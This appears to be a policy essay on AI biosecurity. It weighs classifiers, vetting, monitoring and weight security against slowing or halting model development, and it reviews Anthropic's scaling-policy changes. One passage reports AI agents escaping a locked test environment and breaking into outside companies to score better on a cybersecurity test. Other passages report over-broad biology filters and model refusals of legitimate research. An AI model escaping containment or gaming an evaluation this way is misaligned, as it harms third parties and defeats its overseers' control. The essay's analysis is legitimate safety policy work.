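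## The case for safeguards without a slowdown

Trials have found that AI models help novices a good deal on paper and only a little, if at all, at the bench. One response is to restrict what people can do with existing models while developers go on training stronger ones. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The uplift that researchers have measured is modest.
2. It concerns a narrow set of uses.
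3. Developers can restrict those uses in models they have already built.
4. Halting all development would therefore cost more than the evidence warrants.

### How modest the uplift is

In early 2024 it was easy to defend the claim that language models gave little biological uplift. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that January that the models did not significantly increase the risk of someone making a biological weapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was already online. Peppin and colleagues cited the commission in support of their own similar view. A 2025 presentation to a California State Assembly committee accepted that uplift had arguably been small in early 2024, but gave two likely reasons why misuse was still limited, both of which can change quickly: the models made too many mistakes, and users had not yet learned to get good answers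 from them.

The best evidence for the first step is Active Site's laboratory trial, with its pooled estimate that novices with models succeeded 1.42 times as often on a typical task. Those models date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning abilities that such a person could not find anywhere else. This is much weaker evidence than a trial, because Anthropic gave no figures and was explaining to frustrated customers why the model had blocked their questions. Still, it is hard to reconcile with calling today's uplift modest, a description that fits what novices got from 2025 models but is a guess for newer ones.

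### How narrow the dangerous uses are

Most of what people do with AI models, such as writing software or drafting letters, has nothing to do with pathogens, and a filter on dangerous biology doesn't affect it. In that sense the second step is right. Within biology, dangerous work is much harder to separate from legitimate work. Anthropic points out that the makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, from toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions can also pass off dangerous work as ordinary research.

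Anthropic has restricted more of biology as its models have improved. Its filters on Claude Opus 4 covered only a narrow range of material, but when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, the new model's filters blocked almost every biology question, including some that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic has since let most of the harmless questions through, but ordinary users still cannot get Fable 5's help with virology, toxicology or molecular design. The restrictions affect a small part of everything people use AI for, but they now cover a large part of professional biology.

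### What the safeguards do

The safeguards rely mainly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check whether requests and answers fall within a forbidden area. Anthropic writes a set of rules, prepares examples based on them, and trains the classifier on those examples. When the classifier on Fable 5 flags a request or answer, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user can still get an answer.

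Anthropic at first let its classifier block a great many harmless questions so that it could release Fable 5 for other purposes. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and in its own tests the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. The company reported that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it did not publish a miss rate. The miss rate matters because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to block fewer questions, which can also let more dangerous ones through.

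Even an accurate classifier will flag mostly innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and 100 of them want to cause harm. A classifier that flags 90 percent of the attackers and 1 percent of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 others.

Some of those others are doing medical research. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick gave several models a research question about preparing patient samples for diagnostic tests (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, gave their reports marks between 60 and 85 percent. One question is not enough to tell how often Opus 5.5 refuses legitimate work, but the test shows that a refusal achieves little when someone can get a good answer elsewhere,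 in one case for five cents.

The usual remedy is vetted access, in which the developer checks who a scientist is and then gives them a stronger model or looser filters. Anthropic lets life scientists apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, and OpenAI gives vetted developers of pandemic defences access to its own biology model, according to Hindustan Times. Vetting keeps out unverified users, but it does little to stop a qualified scientist who means harm, and such a person could make better use of the model than most novices.

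Account monitoring looks for patterns that no single message would reveal. Anthropic's staff watch for misuse across all its models, and Hindustan Times reports that the company has repeatedly shut down attempts, including research that could have supported biological weapons work. This is evidence that monitoring catches some people, but nobody knows how many it misses. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, because many businesses do not want a supplier to keep their conversations. For now, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retaining their data, while it prepares a system that would store the records in a cloud account the customer controls.

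The other safeguards depend on protecting the model's weights, because a thief with a copy could run it without filters, vetting or monitoring. The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal rules on weight security, outside audits or incident reporting. It considers the companies' own frameworks useful but inconsistent and vulnerable to competitive pressure.

The UK AI Security Institute's testers have shown that filters can fail. RAND recommends combining several layers, according to Hindustan Times, because no single safeguard can prevent someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon. If filters stopped 90 percent of the help and monitoring stopped half of the rest, together they would stop 95 percent. That assumes their failures are unrelated, which is optimistic, since a person careful enough to get past one is probably careful enough to get past the other.

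### The uplift that remains

A simple formula gives the uplift left over once safeguards are in place. Write the risk ratio without safeguards as 1 + u, so that u is the extra success the model brings, as a share of the success rate without it. If safeguards block a share b of the model's help, the ratio falls to

1 + u(1 − b)

Active Site's pooled estimate gives u = 0.42. If safeguards remove 90% of that uplift (b = 0.9), the ratio falls from 1.42 to 1 + 0.42 × 0.1, or 1.042. If these ratios held for the trial's core sequence, a model with safeguards would raise successes per 1,000 novices from 66 to about 69, compared with about 94 for a model without them.

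The 0.9 is an assumption, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a measured value. Measuring it would be hard because b is the share of help removed, not the share of messages blocked. A filter that blocks nine dangerous questions in ten may remove much less than 90 percent of the help if the tenth answer is the one the user needs, or more if the user needs all ten.

The table gives the remaining ratio for different values of u and b. The second row uses the upper end of the trial's interval, and the third uses an uplift ten times the pooled estimate.

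| Ratio with no safeguards | Half the help blocked | 90% blocked | 99% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 2.62 | 1.81 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| 5.20 | 3.10 | 1.42 | 1.04 |

If uplift grew tenfold and safeguards still blocked 90 percent of it, users would get as much help from the protected model as they now get from an unprotected one. Developers would have to block 99 percent to return the protected model to 1.04. The third step of the argument therefore holds only if safeguards keep improving as models do, and the published evidence covers too short a time to show whether they will.

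Makers of open-weight models have no control over downloaded copies, so b is close to zero and the ratio goes back to 1.42. An attacker can also choose the most helpful model available. Suppose an open-weight model gives half as much help as the best protected one, so its u is 0.21. The attacker can then get a ratio of 1.21 however good the protected model's filters are, and raising the protected model's b from 0.9 to 0.99 would not lower that ratio.

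How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading models. The 2025 presentation to the California State Assembly committee described open-weight models as less capable "for the moment". A year later, two of them scored higher than Opus 5 on Constantinides and Quick's question, although one scored lower than Opus 5 when run at a lower setting. Developers' last chance to apply a safeguard to an open-weight model is before release, by withholding it or training it differently.

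### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Nobody can observe how many attacks a safeguard prevents, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate it. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change under various assumptions.

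| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk, and the two measures remove 0.85 points, or about 89 percent of that increase. This is close to the 0.9 in the formula only by coincidence, because the 0.9 concerns the help a person gets from a model rather than the risk of an epidemic.

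The institute's summary gives only the combined effect of the two measures, so it is unclear how much the safeguards on models would achieve without the DNA screening. The safeguards the experts had in mind also went beyond filters to include a requirement that the most capable models stay closed, which would end open-weight releases at the frontier. The forecast therefore does not support a policy that puts safeguards on hosted models but does not restrict open-weight ones.

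There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. By the participants' own reasoning, that put the annual risk at about 1.5 percent. Yet in the institute's later survey, which ran alongside the Active Site trial, a different group of 77 people still gave a median of 0.3 percent. Either the first group had overestimated the importance of the written test, or the second had not taken o3's result into account. Parry and colleagues also report that the middle half of the second group's answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

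The two surveys agree better on laboratory skill. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a trial in which half the participants completed the core tasks, the median risk estimate was 1.3 percent, close to the earlier survey's 1.25 percent. In the actual trial, about 5 percent of the novices with models completed the core tasks, which suggests the dangerous scenario was still a long way off in 2025.

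### What governments are doing

Vaccines and early warning systems work against an outbreak whichever AI model the attacker used, and against accidents and natural diseases too. They can therefore cover some of what safeguards on open-weight models cannot. In October 2026 the UK government announced a new organisation to work on such defences. It will be an independent non-profit, and its first projects will be to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

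The UK government is providing £100 million for the AI biosecurity lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to £200 million. The companies are contributing computing power, model credits, access to their most capable systems and technical support, so the lab will have much less than the headline £300 million to spend. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will collaborate on research. The lab has no results yet, and the Cabinet Office does not mention it having any power over the release of models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* also lists £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests models.

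The White House issued rules in November 2026 that will require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers who screen orders and customers. Privately funded buyers are exempt, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Hindustan Times reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking for a law that would cover everyone. Such a law would come closer to the screening the forecasters were asked to imagine.

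### Releasing models between trials

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the Active Site trial, argued in February 2026 that laboratory trials take too long for developers to wait for one before each release. He proposed that researchers instead run one about twice a year and use it to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model can be trusted.

In the meantime, developers could keep releasing models as long as they can reverse the decision. If a trial finds that a model on the company's own servers gives more help than expected, the company can tighten its filters the same day. Righetti thinks a few months at higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. He says the argument fails if the developer cannot take the release back, the possible harm between trials is too great, or the next trial is too far away.

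The first condition rules out open-weight releases of any model that might give serious uplift. It also makes weight security more important, since theft is as irreversible as publication. Withdrawing a hosted model seems feasible. In mid-2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later lifted them, and the news site DIGIT reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore global access to Fable 5. But a company cannot take back answers its model has already given, so "reversible" means that it can stop further help.

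The third condition may be hard to meet. If trials ran every six months, a model released just after one began might wait almost six months for the next. The Active Site trial took two months, and its results appeared six months after that. At that pace, a model could be on sale for almost 14 months before anyone published a laboratory result for it, and by then its maker would probably have replaced it. METR expects future trials to be quicker because researchers now know how to run them. It also suggests that in a period of particular concern, a trial could run continuously, with new participants trying each new model as it is released.

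Righetti also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. He separates when to start work on a safeguard from when it has to work reliably. Classifiers for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a worrying trial result would have to either delay its next model or release it with untested filters. Deploying classifiers early also lets customers and testers find faults.

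Anthropic's record supports him. It put filters on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution, and a year later it knew enough to release Fable 5 behind a very broad filter and narrow it within about two months. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. However, Fable 5 was almost useless to biologists for those two months.

### What a halt would cost

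Stopping the training of stronger models would mean losing whatever they could have contributed, including to medicine. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI reported a collaboration in October 2026 in which about 2,000 AI agents analysed data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, looking for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. But current models did this work, and they would remain available during a halt. The loss would be the difference between what they can do and what their successors would have done, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

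Biologists would lose less from a halt than it first appears, because safeguards already keep most of them from using the strongest models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that Fable models still block professional biology and drug development, and that the company has enrolled only the first participants in a scheme, developed with the US government, to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. The loss would be much larger outside biology, where a halt would deprive programmers, teachers and engineers of better tools because of a danger in one science. This is the strongest argument for safeguards, which can at least be aimed at the dangerous uses.

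In the influenza scenario, the forecasts put the annual risk with safeguards and DNA screening 0.1 percentage points above what it would be without AI. By a rough calculation, that adds 100 expected deaths a year for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and 10,000 for one that kills 10 million. Without the two measures, the figures would be 950 and 95,000. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts a more careful calculation, using the results of capability tests to estimate annual deaths from attacks by lone individuals. It includes estimates from its author, six specialists and five superforecasters, and stresses that the underlying evidence needs to improve. In the influenza scenario, the two measures remove 89 percent of the added expected deaths at either death toll, and they cost little compared with a halt. Whether the remaining 11 percent could justify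 a halt depends mostly on how deadly the epidemic would be and how much uplift future models will give.

Developers can also withhold a model without halting development. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. Anthropic later released Fable 5 to the public with new filters and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. Training could continue in the meantime, and the main drawback was that customers had to wait. But the delay was voluntary. The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive system for reviewing models before release or stopping a deployment, so a competitor with an equally capable model and weaker filters could sell it.

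## The case for slowing or halting development

A safeguard protects people only if it is ready when a dangerous model arrives. If a developer finds a danger and has no safeguard against it, one obvious response is to halt development until it has one. Anthropic promised in 2023 to do this and withdrew the promise in February 2026.

### A halt that depends on a test

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could protect them. The policy named biological weapons as the first kind of misuse Anthropic would develop tests for.

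The words "and/or" cover two different situations. Anthropic planned to control a model's release to manage the risks of people using it, and to control training to manage the risks of the model existing at all, since someone might steal it. A company with unfinished filters would therefore delay a release, while a company that could not protect its weights would stop training. A chatbot that could help make a biological weapon harms nobody while it sits unused on a company's servers, so a worrying trial result justifies a halt in training only if a thief or an insider could get hold of the model.

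People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still accept a conditional halt, because those who think the danger is remote expect never to have to stop. The prospect of a halt also gives a company a reason to build protections early. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without something like it, the company would not have made its biological weapons filters so hard to get around.

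The main difficulty is that the test may never give a clear answer. Anthropic put its Level 3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months and one large laboratory trial later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stops only when it has proved a danger may never stop, while one that stops whenever it cannot prove safety may stop for harmless models.

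### The pledge and its withdrawal

Anthropic kept the promise through several revisions. In May 2025 it still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but the policy had always included an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The next major version let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections.

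Anthropic had also dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before training a model that needed the third. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company released Opus 4 under the third level without having defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had a defined process for making changes.

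In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the larger change. First, its models now passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, no single company could meet some of the higher requirements, such as protecting weights from the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers impossible at present. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

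Karnofsky adds that the pledge was distorting the company's risk assessments. Under the old policy, crossing either of two higher thresholds, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for AI that speeds up AI research, would have required protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. Everyone involved therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company great damage. He thinks Anthropic made no unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. He also believes a company that stops alone achieves little, because competitors close behind would treat its pause as an opportunity.

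Anthropic still promises to keep its Level 3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. Williams and Freund note that the company now lists protection against theft by states only as a recommendation for the whole industry. In April 2026, according to its version log, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, explaining only that the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. A few weeks later it released Mythos 5, though it was much less confident than before that the model fell short of that threshold. Under the old policy, a similar judgement might have decided whether Anthropic could continue training.

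Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. A third thought the discussion had ignored an obvious conflict of interest, since Anthropic's leaders stand to become very rich when the company goes public. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said he had seen few specific examples of anyone relying on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless.

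Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think a company should admit its constraints rather than leave in place a promise it will not honour. But they point out that a pause would have alarmed people in a way that a published report never will, even one that calls the risk unacceptable.

The critics are right that ordinary readers would have taken the pledge as binding. Karnofsky is probably also right that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason to reach comfortable conclusions. Both problems arise because the company that runs the test also faces the consequences of the result. An outside body with the power to act on the result would help with both, but neither version of the policy creates one.

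### Precaution

One can also favour a slowdown even if no danger has been measured. The Active Site trial could not rule out a gain of more than two and a half times, by the time its results appeared newer models had replaced the ones it tested, and the harm could be millions of deaths. A company that waits for a precise estimate before slowing development may get it too late to prevent that harm.

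The width of the trial's interval adds little to this argument. Expected harm depends on the average of the possible ratios, which is close to the central estimate. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided shape common for ratios, an estimate of 1.42 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 has an average of about 1.5. The interval does not cover the bigger unknowns, because the trial did not test 2026 models, experts or projects with connected stages.

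The size of the possible harm matters far more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario, with safeguards and DNA screening, AI adds an expected 10,000 deaths a year if the epidemic would kill 10 million people, but a million if it would kill a billion. People who agree about every trial result can therefore still differ a hundredfold in how many deaths they expect AI to add.

Speeding up trials would address the argument about timing at far less cost than slowing down the industry. Suppose a trial takes eight months from the first session to the published result, and a company releases a stronger model every four months. Each result then describes a model two generations old. Releasing models half as often would cut that lag to one generation, and so would running trials twice as fast. A slowdown becomes the better option only if researchers cannot speed up enough, which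 is possible, since novices need weeks to learn bench work however well funded the trial is.

Precaution also lacks an obvious stopping point. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion column, recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, because of fears about fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive. The columnist argues that a more powerful model should not automatically justify more control, and that people who predict catastrophe should produce evidence. This is a fair objection to precaution that sets no test for when it is justified. But GPT-2 is a weak example for biology, because the little damage it did is almost no evidence about models that outscore virologists.

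### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights calls for more caution than hosting the model, because a company can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall published weights. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new model gives dangerous uplift, that researchers would discover this six months after its release, and that attackers could otherwise use the model for five years. If the company hosts the model and withdraws it on discovery, attackers have it for a tenth of that time, so the expected harm is 1 percent of what a dangerous model would cause over the five years. If the company publishes the weights, the expected harm is 10 percent, so the same uncertainty justifies ten times as much caution.

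Specialised biological tools already raise this problem. Transformer notes that most are open-source and have no guardrails. Companies also worry about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so copies some of its ability without stealing its weights. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation "operations". Anthropic fears that people could misuse open-weight models for biological attacks, but it says it has never advocated banning such models.

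Most of this is a reason to withhold weights, which a developer can do while continuing to train models. Theft is the exception, because unreleased models can be stolen. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its Level 3 security standard, according to its version log. A halt would at least leave no stronger model to steal. But the thieves most likely to succeed work for states, which already have trained biologists and laboratories. Unless the state passed the model on, the main danger would be uplift to experts.

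The effect of a slowdown on open-weight models would depend on whether their makers need to distill the leading companies' models. If they do, open-weight models would improve more slowly when the leading companies slowed down. If they don't, and only the leading companies stopped, models with no effective filters would catch up with the filtered ones.

### Experts whose questions look ordinary

Filters may miss a malicious scientist, because they work best against people whose questions look suspicious. Suppose an unfiltered model would double any user's success rate, and filters block 90 percent of that gain for novices but 30 percent for experts. Novices would then succeed 1.1 times as often as they would without the model, and experts 1.7 times as often. Vetting might not stop such scientists either, since US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at an army biodefence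 laboratory.

If a developer cannot tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, it can only give the ability to all users, withhold it from all of them, or avoid creating it. This is the most direct argument from biology for a slowdown, because better filters may not solve the problem.

The concern about skilled users has the least evidence behind it, because there has been no laboratory trial with experts. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr, a Greek news site summarising a New York Times analysis. The analysis describes models trained directly on genetic data as the greater danger, and a slowdown aimed at general chatbots might not affect those models. However, the same article reports that some recent requests to Anthropic's models about pathogens seem to have come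 from state laboratories abroad, so the concern is not only theoretical.

Governments can also screen DNA orders and check who works with dangerous pathogens. These controls apply whichever model an expert uses, and they do not take AI help away from vaccine researchers. They are weaker against a state that runs its own laboratories and makes its own DNA.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee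 Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The signatories said they were concerned that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an unpredictable amount.

OpenAI paused training that summer after its AI agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No company appears to have paused training in 2026 because of a biological finding.

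Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for developers to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He mentioned bioterrorism only in a list of risks, alongside cyberattacks. He used "pacing" to mean continuing to train models while allowing enough time to make them safe and for outside evaluators to confirm that they were. He proposed that evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he would not accept a slowdown that let China overtake the United States.

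When Amodei writes about biology, he usually proposes something narrower. In January he described classifiers as the answer to his fear that AI could make everyone a virologist, and said they took up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models (Observer, *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks*, 2026). In June he joined Altman and Demis Hassabis in calling for laws to stop people using AI to create biological weapons (Semafor, *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*). In September he asked the UN Security Council to support a ban on AI bioweapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026).

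Executives have a commercial reason to prefer narrow remedies, so their choices are not independent evidence. But Amodei called for the industry to slow down because of other dangers, and biology was not his main reason even though he takes it seriously.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and these limits would apply regardless of the results of any biology trial.

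In his September essay, he wrote that he thought early calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. For biological risk, there are now several good uses for that time: researchers could run a trial with experts, governments could extend DNA screening to private buyers, and the UK's new biosecurity laboratory could start producing results. A slowdown of a year or two would help if those projects finished in that time, but would achieve much less if nobody funded them.

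### What a halt would not fix

A halt would leave today's models in use, so it would prevent only the extra uplift from stronger models. It would also delay medical benefits. Amodei, who runs an AI company, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Others expect much slower progress, but a smaller benefit would still matter. If a one-year halt delayed a single treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, 10,000 more people would die. With safeguards, the influenza scenario adds the same number of expected deaths for an epidemic that kills 10 million. For an epidemic that kills a billion people, the delayed treatments would have to save a million lives a year to offset the benefit of the halt.

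Withholding a dangerous model or its weights would avoid much of the harm a halt would do, because the developer could still use the model for defensive research. A halt is broader than necessary unless the model would be dangerous even if withheld.

A broad slowdown or halt has the advantage that it would not depend on judging whether filters are good enough, which outsiders cannot do without seeing tests that companies mostly keep private. One of Karnofsky's critics argued that limits on the computing power used in training would need no complicated testing. They would be cruder than a rule about biology, but easier to enforce. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political appetite for them.

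### Which results would support which response

To support a slowdown or a halt, researchers would need trials of successive models that show whether uplift is rising. Each trial would need one group using the model with its safeguards and another using it without them. The table applies only if the results are precise enough to trust. The third column lists the other necessary conditions, which uplift trials cannot establish.

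| Trial result | Response it would support | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference, but too few successes to rule out a doubling | Existing safeguards as a precaution, and a larger trial | Misuse during the wait is unlikely, and the developer can withdraw the model |
| Novices succeed about twice as often at the bench, but safeguards remove most of the gain | More safeguards | The model stays on the company's servers |
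| The same gain, and safeguards remove little of it | Withheld release until they do | Attackers cannot get equal help from another model |
| A clear laboratory gain from a model whose developer plans to publish the weights | Withheld weights | The model helps more than those already available to download |
| Experts gain a great deal on hard laboratory work, and reviewers cannot tell harmful requests from legitimate ones | Withheld general release, plus a slowdown if the next model would add much more | Screening of materials and people would not stop most attempts |
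| Gains grow with each new model, faster than safeguards improve | Slowdown | Developers and governments have a use for the time, and the main competitors slow down too |
| Most novices complete a connected project, or experts gain major help with new weapons, and the next model would add more | Halt until protections are ready | The company cannot keep a stronger model from thieves, and other developers also stop |
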